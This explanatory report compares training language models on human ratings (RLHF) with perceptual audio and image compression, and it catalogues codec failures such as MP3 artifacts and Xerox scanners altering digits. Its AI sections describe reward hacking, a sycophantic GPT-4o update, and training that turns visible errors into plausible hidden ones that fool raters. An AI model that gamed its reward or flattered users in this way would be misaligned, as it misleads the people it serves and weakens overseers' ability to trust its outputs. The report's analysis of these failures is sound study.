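# Does training AI on human ratings hide the errors that raters cannot see? A comparison with perceptual coding

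## What does it mean to compare training on ratings with perceptual coding?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it to turn language models into chatbots, among other things. Perceptual coding is an older method for shrinking sound and picture files. A perceptual codec such as MP3 or JPEG uses its bits to preserve what people can perceive and allows errors elsewhere. Both methods use human judgment as the standard, so both may have the side effect of concentrating errors where the people judging do not notice them.

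Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the Suez Canal. It replies that the canal opened in 1869, joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea, and is 139 kilometres long. The true length is about 193 kilometres. A rater (a person whose judgment of an output helps to train or test a model) has a few minutes to check this answer before moving on to others. The rater approves it because it is clear and well ordered, the date is right, and 139 kilometres sounds plausible.

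An MP3 encoder discards sounds that louder ones would have drowned out, so someone playing a song on a phone hears nothing missing. The file differs from the recording, just as the answer differs from the facts, and in both cases the person judging doesn't notice. But the engineers behind the MP3 wanted that result, while nobody wanted an answer with the wrong canal.

The wrong length is a hidden error, meaning an error that a given rater does not detect with the time and tools allowed. The definition deliberately depends on the rater and these conditions, so the error would no longer be hidden if the same rater had an encyclopedia and ten more minutes.

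### How ratings train a model

RLHF begins with a model that can already follow a request. In this report, "base model" means the model just before training on ratings, although many researchers use the term for an earlier stage. The base model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the best one. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. But the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method.

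People are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer during training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It assigns each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a single number, *r(x, y)*. The usual recipe, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, turns a difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

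Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices. The single score therefore combines everything that influenced the raters, including accuracy, tone, length and layout. In *Lecture 8* of a companion course, Lambert gives a sample comparison in which the bare answer "Paris" loses to one that adds the Eiffel Tower and a date, "the capital since 987". The longer answer may be better, but the training data record only that it won, and an answer with a wrong date could have won just as easily.

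In the last stage, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities towards answers with high scores. Left alone, this process tends to run off into strange text that happens to score well, so developers add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the base model. In its simplest form, training maximizes

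E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over prompts and answers, π is the model in training, π₀ is the base model, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities lie. It is zero when they agree. The constant β sets the price of moving. Neither term contains the length of the Suez Canal. The facts enter only through the raters who noticed them, and through whatever the base model had already learned.

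### What corresponds to what

Lossless compression restores a file exactly, while lossy compression restores only an approximation. Lossy audio coding relies largely on masking, the effect by which a strong signal stops people from noticing a weaker one near it. *The perceptual basis for audio compression* (Kohlrausch, 2007) reports that, in a simple case, noise becomes inaudible once it is about 6 decibels below music in the same frequency range. An encoder can therefore store music less precisely wherever a model of human hearing predicts that the music will mask the resulting noise. A compact disc uses 1.4 million bits per second of stereo sound. Kohlrausch reports that the best coders of 2007 needed 92,000 and still gave listeners CD quality in the great majority of conditions.

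The information a codec can discard depends on who or what receives the result. *Observer Dependent Lossy Image Compression* (2019) describes compression networks trained partly for a measure of human vision and partly for a program that classifies images. Training for the human measure gave smoother, blurrier pictures, while training for the classifier gave sharper ones with a visible checkerboard-like artifact (an error that the codec adds).

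The comparison with RLHF puts the rater in the listener's place, which is reasonable but inexact. Masking comes from the way the ear works, so a listener cannot overcome it by trying harder. A rater's blind spots vary with the time of day, the pay, the subject and whether they have a reference book. The consequences also differ. Music exists for listening, so a loss that no listener can hear does not matter to the listener, but a well-written paragraph that gives the wrong canal length can still cause problems for someone who uses it to plan a voyage.

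The reward model corresponds to the codec's model of hearing, since each predicts a human reaction so that a machine can work without asking a human every time. But engineers build a masking model from hearing experiments and use it only to predict how much noise will go unheard. A reward model predicts approval in general. It does not identify which errors are safe, and its rules are not written down anywhere. Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, makes a related objection to comparing any AI training with MP3s. He argues that a conventional codec discards the same categories of information from every file, by stable and transparent criteria, while what a language model retains is uneven and hard to predict. Sag is writing about copyright and the memorization of training texts, but the objection also applies here, because finding out what a chatbot discards requires measurement, while an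 MP3 encoder's criteria can be looked up.

The bit budget has the loosest match in language model training. A codec has a fixed number of bits, so bits used for the violins are unavailable for the drums. A language model has a finite number of parameters, a finite training run and answers of finite length, so improving one quality might come at the expense of another. But nobody sets this budget as a number, and a model may have room to get both the tone and the canal right. The KL penalty looks more like a budget, and Lambert writes of KL distance "spent", but the penalty discourages change from the base model, whereas a codec uses its bits to encode detail.

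Another difference is that an encoder has the original recording and can compute the distortion, the measured difference between its output and the original. A person rating an answer usually has nothing to compare it with. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) contrasts two ways of testing codecs with people: mean opinion scores, for which raters see only the reconstruction and grade it from 1 to 5, and a variant in which they also see the original. Most rating of chatbot answers resembles the version without the original, which measures perceptual quality, or how real an output looks or sounds to someone who does not have the original.

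### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Training on ratings hides errors" can mean at least three things: neglect, sacrifice and concealment. These labels were coined for this comparison.

The mildest claim, neglect, is that training leaves hidden errors uncorrected because raters don't mark them down. The base model gave the canal's length as 139 kilometres, which is wrong, and the trained model repeats the figure in better prose. The sacrifice claim is that training gives up hidden quality to gain visible quality. In this case the base model had the length right, and the figure went wrong while the model was learning to write paragraphs that raters like. The concealment claim is that training turns visible errors into hidden ones. Here the base model wrote that the canal was 9 kilometres long, which any rater who roughly knew the map would reject, and the trained model writes 139.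 "Concealment" doesn't imply that the model intends to hide anything, because training favours whatever raters approve, and they can approve a plausible wrong number as readily as a right one.

To tell these claims apart, we need to ask the model the same questions before and after training and check its answers against an answer key. An example with invented numbers for 100 questions shows why the ratings alone are not enough. Assume that raters approve every answer in which they see no error.

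| | Correct | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Approved by raters | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 33% |
| After training, neglect | 85 | 5 | 10 | 95 | 67% |
| After training, sacrifice | 77 | 5 | 18 | 95 | 78% |
| After training, concealment | 70 | 5 | 25 | 95 | 83% |

Approval rises from 80 to 95 in every case, although the model improves a great deal under neglect and not at all under concealment. The false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right) can't distinguish the three claims either, because all three predict that it will rise. It doubles even under neglect, where training creates no hidden errors, only because training removes the visible ones.

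We can distinguish neglect, sacrifice and concealment by comparing the trained model's hidden errors with the base model's answers to the same questions. If the base model made the same errors and they were already hidden, this is neglect. If the base model was right, and visible quality rose in the same training run, this suggests sacrifice. If the base model made mistakes that raters caught, this is concealment. Since a model may answer the same question differently each time, the test needs many samples per question. A training run could show some of each.

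The two claims also depend on different parts of the comparison. Training would sacrifice hidden quality for visible quality only if the two competed for something limited, like the bits in perceptual coding. It could neglect hidden quality without any such limit, as long as raters miss some errors.

Concealment is the part of the comparison closest to existing theory. A post introducing *When Your AIs Deceive You* reports a proof that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when the people giving feedback see only part of what happens.

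### Two gaps between the score and the truth

A high score from the reward model can be misleading because the model may wrongly predict how raters would judge the answer, or because the raters themselves may misjudge it.

In Lambert's example of the first gap, models learn to repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives those tokens high scores. Any rater would notice the error and reject the answer. The canal is an example of the second gap. Even a reward model that predicted the rater perfectly would score 139 kilometres highly, because the rater approves of it. More comparisons from the same raters, or a bigger reward model, can narrow the first gap but will do little about the second, which calls for raters who can see more errors.

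Research on RLHF often studies one gap at a time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced people with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model, trained a model against an imitation of it, and measured how the gold-standard score changed. Because the gold-standard model is right by definition, only the first gap can appear in that design. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* studies the second gap by comparing judgments people made under time limits with known correct answers.

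Outside the laboratory, the gaps can occur together. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that validated nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had overpowered the main rewards in training, which suggests a problem with the score. But although expert testers reported that the new version "felt off", users who compared it with the old one also preferred it, so a score that matched users' preferences more closely would not have stopped the release.

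Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, described both problems in a remark that Willison (2024) quotes. He called the reward model "just a vibe check" that estimates what looks good to people, when the goal is to solve the problem, and added that a model soon learns to game it.

### Similar-sounding ideas

The best-known comparison between language models and compression is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), which describes a language model as a lossy copy of the text it learned from. It treats the model's fabrications as compression artifacts, plausible enough that one has to check them against the originals to find them. Raters play no part in this argument, because the loss occurs earlier, when the model learns from text. In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, Cho accepted the analogy but replied that the mismatch between a model and its training text also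 lets the model generalize to sentences it has never seen. He dismissed RLHF in a parenthesis. Chiang's account could well explain where the 139 kilometres came from, but not whether training on ratings then removes such a figure, leaves it alone or produces more like it.

The word "perceptual" can also mislead. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2026) argue that widely used training algorithms already work as "perceptual losses", but they are referring to how people perceive probabilities. They start from prospect theory, an account in behavioural economics of how people choose under uncertainty, which holds that people give extreme outcomes too much weight and ordinary ones too little. For example, a person facing a 20% chance of $100 and a 60% chance of $50 might treat the chances as 30% and 50%. They assume that people distort the probabilities of a model's outputs in the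 same way, and prove that clipping, a standard device for keeping training updates small, is a special case of a sampling method that builds in this distortion. The argument does not require raters to miss errors, and the method also helped on mathematics problems for which a program checks the final answer.

The full comparison between hidden errors in RLHF and the errors of a perceptual codec does not seem to have appeared in print, though its parts are in the literature. The closest work is Conklin's essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, which says that "post-training changes the codec", meaning that what counts as distortion changes once people's preferences become the target. The research behind the essay, *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), offers some early measurements. In two families of models, post-training could increase the information about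 human preferences in a model's internal representations while hardly changing how much those representations retained about the input overall. Across 47 models, those with more preference information also did better on benchmarks (a correlation of 0.76). This fits poorly with any crude version of the sacrifice claim, on which pleasing raters should make models less competent across the board, but a correlation between different models cannot show what any one of them lost in training.

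Conklin and colleagues left a fuller account of post-training to future work. It was still their next project in June, when Bhatia (2026) wrote up an interview with two of them in *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting*. A table in Conklin's essay shows what each kind of compression discards. It lists frequencies outside human hearing for MP3 and subtle colour variations for JPEG, but has only a question mark for a language model whose goal is to generate responses that humans prefer.

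## How does a perceptual codec decide what to throw away?

An MP3 encoder saves most of its space by storing audible frequencies less precisely. It also discards frequencies outside human hearing, as Conklin's table shows, but this saves little because a compact disc contains few of them. According to Kohlrausch, a compact disc stops at 18 to 20 kilohertz, roughly the upper limit of human hearing.

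A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that each give the strength of the signal at one instant. A compact disc holds 44,100 samples per second for each channel and stores each sample in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 levels. Rounding to these levels (quantization) leaves small errors, known as quantization noise, that sound like a faint hiss. Removing one bit from each sample halves the number of levels and raises the noise by 6 decibels. (An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the power, and 20 means a hundred times.) Cutting each sample from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the file to a quarter of its size but raise the noise by 72 decibels, which anyone would hear. A perceptual codec also adds a lot of noise, but only where the music will mask it.

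### Sweeping noise under the rug

Researchers at Bell Laboratories worked out an early version of this approach for speech in the 1970s. Speech coders of the time tried to minimize the average squared error. In *Predictive Coding of Speech Signals and Subjective Error Criteria*, Atal and Schroeder objected that this measure does not match how people hear distortion, because the audibility of noise depends on how its spectrum (its distribution across frequencies) compares with the spectrum of the speech.

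Schroeder had already seen a physical measurement differ from human judgment. In *Speech and Hearing*, a 1983 lecture to phoneticians, he recalled an early filter of his that improved the signal-to-noise ratio of noisy speech by more than 20 decibels. Listeners found the filtered speech less noisy but no easier to understand.

Schroeder's work with Atal and J. L. Hall, published in 1979, went better. Speech concentrates its energy in a few frequency regions called formants, while the noise from their coder had a flat spectrum, so it was easiest to hear between the formants. They calculated how loud the noise would seem to a listener alongside the speech, then reshaped its spectrum to minimize that loudness. Schroeder described this as sweeping the noise under the "formant rug". The noise became practically inaudible, even when the coder used only one bit per sample for the part of the signal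 it could not predict.

### Splitting the sound

An MP3 encoder splits music into frequency bands, estimates how much noise the music will mask in each band, allocates bits accordingly, and packs the result into a file.

The encoder first cuts the recording into overlapping frames of a few hundredths of a second and divides each frame into 576 narrow frequency bands. Coders work in bands because rounding errors made in one band stay there when the decoder puts the sound back together, as Veldhuis explains in *Bit Rates in Audio Source Coding* (1992). The encoder can therefore choose a different noise level for each part of the spectrum.

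The inner ear also separates frequencies, because different places along a membrane in the cochlea respond most strongly to different frequencies. Painter and Spanias, in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, compare it to a bank of overlapping filters. A strong sound can keep the ear from detecting a weaker one at the same place on the membrane. Sounds interfere in this way within a range of frequencies called the critical band, which is about 100 hertz wide at low frequencies and about a fifth of the centre frequency above 500 hertz. About 25 critical bands cover the range of hearing.

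### Estimating what the music will mask

The masking threshold is the level below which one sound is inaudible in the presence of another, and it depends heavily on the kind of sound doing the masking. In measurements that Painter and Spanias report, a narrow band of noise at 80 decibels hid a pure tone of up to 76 decibels at the same frequency, but a pure tone at 80 decibels hid noise of only up to 56 decibels. A flute, whose sound is close to a pure tone, therefore hides much less of the noise an encoder adds than a drum does.

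Masking also extends into neighbouring critical bands, and it reaches further up in frequency than down. In a common model, the masking threshold falls by about 10 decibels per critical band towards higher frequencies and by 25 towards lower ones.

A loud sound can also mask weaker ones for 50 to 300 milliseconds after it stops, but for only 1 or 2 milliseconds before it starts. This makes a sudden drumbeat hard to encode, because quantization noise spreads over the whole frame and can begin too long before the drumbeat to be masked. Researchers disagree about how long the backward effect lasts, but they generally accept that it depends on the listeners' training. Practice changes what people can hear in at least this case, so the contrast between a listener's fixed limits and a rater's variable ones is not absolute.

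The MPEG-1 standard, which defines MP3, includes two procedures for turning such measurements into thresholds. Painter and Spanias go through the simpler one:

1. Measure the spectrum of a 12-millisecond stretch of sound.
2. Treat any peak that stands at least 7 decibels above its surroundings as a tone, and the remaining energy in each critical band as noise.
3. Ignore any of these maskers that are too faint to hear, and the weaker of any two that lie within half a critical band of each other.
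4. Calculate the threshold that each remaining masker produces at the frequencies around it.
5. Add these thresholds together, along with the threshold of hearing in silence.

In one frame of pop music, the noise had to be more than 20 decibels below the music at some frequencies, but at others a gap of less than 3 decibels was enough. Some of the treble was inaudible under the rest of the music, so it needed no bits.

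These calculations involve some guesswork. The encoder has no information about how loud the playback will be, so the models assume a volume at which the faintest sound the format can store is about as loud as the faintest sound a person can hear. The combined effect of several sounds is also uncertain, because most measurements concern a single weak sound under a single strong one, whereas an encoder adds noise in every band at once. Veldhuis describes an experiment with noise in ten adjacent critical bands, each at a level where the masking sound would have hidden it on its own. Together they were audible until he lowered them all by 9 decibels. He suspected that other coders had been able to ignore this effect only because their thresholds were cautious.

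### Fitting the noise to the budget

Many transmission and storage systems require a fixed bit rate, so an encoder cannot always give each frame the bits it needs to keep the noise just below the threshold. *Transform Coding of Audio Signals Using Perceptual Noise Criteria* (Johnston, 1988) describes a forerunner of MP3 that deals with this by trial and error. The coder calculates a threshold for each critical band, counts the bits needed to keep the noise at those thresholds, and multiplies all the thresholds by a common factor. It repeats the counting and scaling until the total fits the bit rate.

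When a passage needs more bits than the bit rate allows, the factor raises the noise above the masking threshold, where people may start to hear it. Very quiet passages leave bits to spare, so the coder stores them up to 20 decibels more precisely than masking requires.

The last step packs the numbers into fewer bits without losing information. After quantization many of the numbers are small or zero, so an MP3 encoder gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. The decoder reverses the codes, scales the numbers back up and recombines the bands. It needs no model of hearing, because the encoder chooses what to discard. Engineers can therefore improve the masking model without changing anyone's player.

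### The allocation rule

A formula shows how an ideal encoder of this kind would share out its bits. Suppose that one component of the signal, such as a frequency band, has variance *V* (its average power) and perceptual weight *w*, which is high where people readily notice noise. The component receives

max(0, ½ log₂(*wV* / *T*)) bits per sample,

where *T* is a noise level common to all the components. The encoder raises *T* when bits are short and lowers it when they are plentiful.

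The formula follows from the bound that Veldhuis uses for random signals with a bell-curve distribution. Coding a component of variance *V* so that the noise has variance *D* takes at least ½ log₂(*V*/*D*) bits. One extra bit therefore cuts the noise power to a quarter. That bit helps most where the weighted noise, *wD*, is largest, so an encoder that always puts the next bit there ends up with the same weighted noise, *T*, in every component that gets any bits. Substituting *D* = *T*/*w* into the bound gives the formula.

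The zero applies to components that are too weak, or matter too little to listeners, to be worth any bits. Omitting such a component causes an error equal to its variance, which is within the allowance of *T*/*w*. The version without perceptual weights is called reverse water-filling, and TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling* presents it as the foundation of transform coding, the family of methods that includes JPEG.

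In this example, three components, A, B and C, have variances 16, 4 and 1. Their weights are 1, 0.25 and 1, so noise in B is a quarter as noticeable as the same amount of noise in A or C. The table compares this case with one where all the weights are equal and one where the encoder has more bits.

| | Bits for A, B, C | Total bits | Noise in A, B, C | Total noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, *T* = 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
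| B has weight 0.25, *T* = 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1, 4, 1 | 6 |
| B has weight 0.25, *T* = 0.25 | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.25, 1, 0.25 | 1.5 |

With equal weights, B would have received one bit. Because few people would notice its absence, B has a lower weight and gets no bits, so it disappears even though it has four times the power of C. This saves a bit and doubles the total noise from 3 to 6, with two thirds of it in B. But the weighted noise is still 1 in each component, so if the weights are right, listeners should be no worse off.

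In the last row, the encoder keeps B again. The weights are the same and noise in B is still as hard to notice, but the encoder now has five bits to distribute instead of two. A codec drops content because bits are scarce, and uses inaudibility only to choose what to drop first. This is why Johnston's coder kept more detail than it needed in quiet passages.

Real encoders only approximate the formula. Veldhuis points out that the simple rounding in most audio coders uses about a quarter of a bit per sample more than the bound, and that the file must also include the bit allocation for the decoder. But music made up of pure tones does not behave like a random signal and can take fewer bits than the bound.

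### Perceptual entropy

The same reasoning gives an estimate of how small a file can get before people notice. Johnston (1988), in *Estimation of perceptual entropy using noise masking criteria*, proposed counting the bits per sample that a short section of sound needs when the noise in every band is exactly at the masking threshold. He called the result perceptual entropy, after entropy, the information-theory measure for exact copies. Telephone speech averaged 1.4 bits per sample and peaked at 2.1.

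For music with frequencies up to 15 kilohertz, only 1.8% of his measurements were above 2 bits per sample, and none was above 2.23. A compact disc uses 16 bits per sample. Kohlrausch reaches a similar figure with a simpler calculation. If noise 10 decibels below the music is inaudible, about 2 bits per sample are enough.

Johnston was surprised to find that piano and flute, which engineers considered hard to encode, had low perceptual entropy, while unaccompanied singing and rock had high perceptual entropy. Veldhuis's comparison of tubular bells with a symphony orchestra suggests an explanation. The bells had most of their power in a few critical bands, so a coder had to be precise only in those, while the orchestra's power was spread across the whole spectrum.

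Perceptual entropy is only as reliable as the masking model used to calculate it, and it is not a strict lower limit on the bit rate. Painter and Spanias put the worst case for CD-quality music at about 2.1 bits per sample, but reported that several coders came close to transparency at around 1 bit per sample.

### JPEG's version

JPEG applies the idea to pictures with less calculation. It separates brightness from colour. Because people see fine detail much better in brightness than in colour, encoders often halve the colour resolution in both directions, which discards three quarters of the colour samples. JPEG then describes each block of 8 by 8 samples as a mixture of 64 patterns, ranging from a uniform patch to a fine checkerboard. A quantization table lists a step size for each pattern, and the encoder divides the pattern's strength by its step and rounds to a whole number. In the standard's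 example table for brightness, the step is 16 for the uniform patch and 99 for the finest pattern. A strength of 45 in the uniform patch is stored as 3, which the decoder restores as 48. The same strength in the finest pattern rounds to 0, so the pattern vanishes. Basic JPEG usually uses the same table for the whole picture, so it does not estimate how much error a busy area will hide. Watson (1997) describes a measure of picture error that includes such an estimate, giving each error less weight when the same pattern is strong in the original.

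### Testing whether anyone can hear the difference

Engineers call a codec transparent when even a sensitive listener cannot tell its output from the original. Masking models and programs that estimate quality automatically can only predict whether a codec is transparent, so the decisive test requires human listeners.

Johnston played pairs of two-second clips to 43 listeners, including speech researchers and members of his company's audiophile club. One clip in each pair was the original and the other had been through his coder at 4 bits per sample. Asked to pick the original, the listeners succeeded 47% of the time, which is no better than guessing. (In an earlier round, Johnston had thrown out the answers of one person who turned out to be flipping a coin.)

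A result like that could also come from a test too crude to reveal a real difference. As a check, Johnston had added random noise to a few clips of organ music, at only a thousandth of the music's amplitude. Listeners picked the clean version 87% of the time. Such noise has a flat spectrum, so listeners probably heard it at frequencies where the organ was too quiet to mask it. His coder could add far more noise without anyone noticing, because its noise followed the masking threshold.

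The standard procedure today is stricter. It is set out in BS.1116, *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), published by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. A listener switches freely between three versions of a clip lasting 10 to 25 seconds. Version A is the original. Of B and C, one is the original again and the other is the coded version, and neither the listener nor the person running the test knows which is which. The listener grades B and C against A, from 5 for an imperceptible difference down to 1 for a very annoying one. Someone who hears no difference will mark down the hidden original about as often as the coded version, so a statistical test can identify listeners who were guessing, and the organizers can leave out their grades.

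The ITU wants only expert listeners for codec tests. Before the test, they study the artifacts, preferably in small groups so that they can point out to each other what they hear. This training can turn people with little initial ability into experts. The clips must strain the particular codec, because ordinary music may not reveal its flaws. The test is demanding so that it will expose problems that consumers might otherwise discover after long use, and its results are not meant to represent the general public.

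A finding of "no difference" counts only if the experimenters can show that their test would have detected one. When listeners can't tell any codec's output from the original, the ITU suggests adding flaws known to be audible to experts but not to other people. If some listeners miss these flaws, the experimenters have to replace those listeners and run the test again. Similarly, a rater's approval of a chatbot's answer is evidence that the answer is right only to the extent that the rater would have noticed if it were wrong.

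As codecs improve, fewer people can hear the artifacts that remain. The ITU warns that a listener who was expert enough for one test may have to guess in the next, and that these guesses can hide real differences that other listeners hear.

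## What have codecs got wrong without anyone noticing at first?

In July 1990 and spring 1991, Swedish Radio ran large listening tests of codecs that broadcasters hoped to use for digital radio. Grewin and Rydén (1991) reported the results for MPEG, the committee behind the MP3 standard. The tests used the three-version design that BS.1116 now prescribes. Swedish Radio had developed that design, according to *Methods for Quality Assessment of Low Bit-Rate Audio Codecs*. Sixty expert listeners completed more than 20,000 trials, and Swedish Radio concluded that two codecs were good enough for broadcasting.

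Bart Locanthi, who chaired a committee on such codecs at the Audio Engineering Society (AES), then asked Swedish Radio for a tape of coded music. Almost at once he heard a stray tone at 1.5 kilohertz. The staff at Swedish Radio were surprised to have missed it, but they could hear it once he pointed it out. When asked why they had missed such an obvious flaw, they said he "knew what to listen for".

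People who distrust blind tests like this story, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest. It comes from Robert Harley's *The AES Workshop on Data Compression* (1992), a report in the hi-fi magazine Stereophile. Harley had heard a recorded talk by Locanthi at the workshop, but the talk was missing from the official cassettes, so he wrote from memory and notes. When John Atkinson retold the story in Stereophile in 1994, he cited the magazine's own earlier reports. Harley's account also does not make clear whether the tone was audible in the clips that the sixty listeners heard. The tests certainly took place and the tone probably existed, but it is hard to say how badly the panel failed.

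Swedish Radio's own explanation of the episode is more convincing than Harley's view that blind testing had failed. Hiding the labels doesn't stop anyone from hearing a whistle, and the staff heard the tone as soon as they knew about it, although neither their ears nor the codec had changed. Atkinson concluded more narrowly that a finding of "no difference" applies only to the conditions of that test, which holds even if the details are wrong.

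### Learning to hear the artifacts

Erne (2001) pointed out in *Perceptual Audio Coders “What to listen for”* that audio engineers had spent more than 40 years learning to recognize the faults of analogue equipment. Perceptual codecs produced unfamiliar ones. One is pre-echo, a faint burst of quantization noise just before a sudden sound such as a drumbeat or a click of castanets. Better encoders look ahead for sudden sounds and switch to shorter frames, which uses extra bits.

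Another artifact is a warbling in the treble known as "birdies". When bits are scarce, an encoder may drop a high-frequency band in one frame and restore it in the next. Pena and Alexandre, in *Artifacts in frequency and their variation in time ("Birdies")*, demonstrate the effect with five steady tones that blend into a single note. Without the tone at 1,320 hertz, the other four still sound like one note, with a different timbre. But when that tone switches on and off repeatedly, it stands out as a separate sound. A masking model that calculates each frame separately does not account for this, because people group sounds over time.

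The AES published a disc in 2001 to teach people to hear codec artifacts, with examples that ranged from subtle to obvious. Nine listeners graded most of its clips. In *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation*, Sporer and Dick later applied the current rule, which excludes anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 out of 100, and found that several of the nine failed it.

### Noise that comes out of hiding

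A masking model rests on the assumption that people will listen to the decoded sound as it is, but in radio the sound often goes through more codecs first. A reporter's recorder may compress an interview, and the line to the studio, the archive and the transmitter may each compress it again.

Each encoder uses the sound it receives to estimate how much noise the listener will tolerate. As *Maintaining Audio Quality in Cascaded Psychoacoustic Coding* explains, this estimate takes no account of noise from earlier codecs. The encoder treats that noise as part of the music and may even rely on it to mask further noise. If ten passes each add the same amount of independent noise, the total noise is 10 decibels higher than after one pass, while the music is no louder. Herre's *Tandem Coding* includes recordings of such a series, made with a codec that sounds good after one pass but leaves little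 margin for more. In a listening test that Sporer and Dick describe, scores ranged from 92 down to 40 out of 100, depending on the number of passes through one codec.

In 2005, Marston and Mason, two BBC engineers, reported tests of 36 chains of five codecs. They found that a chain could badly damage the sound even when each codec did little harm on its own. They had looked for codecs that clashed with each other and found none, so testing codecs for bad pairings would not have prevented the problem.

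Radio World's *With IBOC Coming, and More Codecs Than Ever Already in Use* describes how parts of some national programmes sounded fine on the North Carolina station WUNC but came out severely garbled from a transmitter that relayed its signal in another town. The engineers reproduced the fault with a recording from Scotland that had passed through three codecs before it reached WUNC. The link to the relay added a fourth. Anyone checking the sound at WUNC would have approved it, and that would have been the right decision for WUNC's own listeners.

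Noise can also become audible without another codec. *Predicting and preventing unmasking incurred in coded audio post-processing* (Goodwin, Hipple and Link, 2005) showed that filtering a decoded recording or shifting its pitch can expose noise that was inaudible before. For instance, turning down a loud note with an equalizer may leave the noise that the note was masking. Playing a recording at half speed should also expose noise, because it doubles the length of any pre-echo, while the ear still misses only the last millisecond or two before a loud sound.

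Goodwin and colleagues proposed stricter encoder thresholds to allow for a given set of changes. Herre recommends that the early codecs in a chain be much better than the final result needs to be. Both remedies use more bits, and engineers can apply them only to uses they foresee.

### Clean pages with the wrong numbers

In July 2013 someone scanned a construction plan on a Xerox machine and printed the scan. The copy listed one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reports that a figure of 21.11 on the original plan had become 14.13. David Kriesel, a German technology researcher, investigated. His *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes a second case, in which a 65 in a table of costs had become an 85. People noticed because the costs should have been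 in ascending order.

The machines weren't trying to read the text, since Kriesel had switched off character recognition. The fault lay in how they compressed the picture of the page. They saved it in JBIG2, a format designed for scanned text, which allows an encoder to save space as follows:

1. Cut the page into small patches, such as single characters.
2. Group the patches that look alike.
3. Store one patch from each group.
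4. Record where on the page the decoder should paste it.

For a page with 300 copies of the letter *e*, the encoder then needs to store only a few pictures of an *e*. But if its test for a match is too loose, a small 6 can end up in a group of 8s, and the decoder pastes an 8 in its place. The wrong digit looks sharp because it is a real 8 from elsewhere on the page. A lossless version of the method also stores the differences between each patch and its substitute, so the decoder can restore the 6. Xerox seems to have left out that step.

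In small type, a 6 and an 8 differ by only a few dots. A distortion measure that counts wrong dots would therefore give a low error score to a page where one replaced the other, and a higher one to a page covered in harmless specks.

The Xerox support staff whom Kriesel contacted had never heard of the problem. A vice president then told him that the company knew characters could change in the "normal" compression mode, and that the manual mentioned it. Xerox told customers that the factory settings, which used a higher quality mode, were safe. Kriesel reproduced the errors in that mode too, and on 12 August Xerox confirmed that a bug introduced eight years earlier could alter numbers in every mode. The bug affected hundreds of thousands of machines.

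People found these errors because the numbers conflicted with something else on the page, either the size of a room or the order of a column. A closer look at the print quality would not have exposed them. A wrong digit in a telephone number could have gone unnoticed indefinitely. The file contains no trace of the original digit, so once the paper is gone, there is nothing to check it against. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security banned JBIG2 for archives in 2015.

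### Neural codecs

A neural codec uses networks trained on many pictures or recordings, and its decoder can fill in details that the file does not contain. *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (Hofer and Böhme, 2024) includes a photograph with the number 2264-7668 in a small part of it. After neural compression, the number clearly reads 2254-7664, and Google's text recognition software read the same wrong number as people did. A JPEG file of the same size makes the digits hard to read, but people can see the damage and have reason not to trust them.

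Hofer and Böhme call such an error a miscompression. Their test is whether a person asked to describe the relevant part of the picture would describe the decoded version differently from the original. They examined 552 images, found miscompressions with all five codecs they tried, and sorted them into three types:

| Type | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Brightness, colour or the strength of fine detail | A car's brake lights go out; the cross on a church tower disappears |
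| Geometry | Position, angle or outline | A French flag looks like graffiti; a leaf looks like a crack in the ground |
| Shape | The form of an object | An 8 becomes a 6; a green arrow on a traffic light becomes a plain green light |

Hofer and Böhme add a separate label, "symbol", for errors of any type that affect something with an agreed meaning, such as a digit, a road sign or a wedding ring. A tiny change to one of these can reverse the message. The errors mostly affected small details and seemed unpredictable, but Hofer and Böhme did not measure how common they are. Of the two codecs they studied most closely, they noticed that one was more likely to visibly garble text, and they considered this safer than a neat but wrong reconstruction.

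JPEG AI, a neural successor to JPEG, became an international standard in February 2025. Bergmann, Brand and Riess (2025), in *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*, warn that its artifacts may change what a picture shows. Programs that detect AI-generated images also easily mistake real photographs for fakes after JPEG AI compression, and retraining them has not helped much. Hofer and Böhme had already objected that the case for the standard emphasized surveillance and self-driving cars, uses for which they considered neural compression unready. But their examples come from other codecs, so they don't show how often JPEG AI makes such mistakes.

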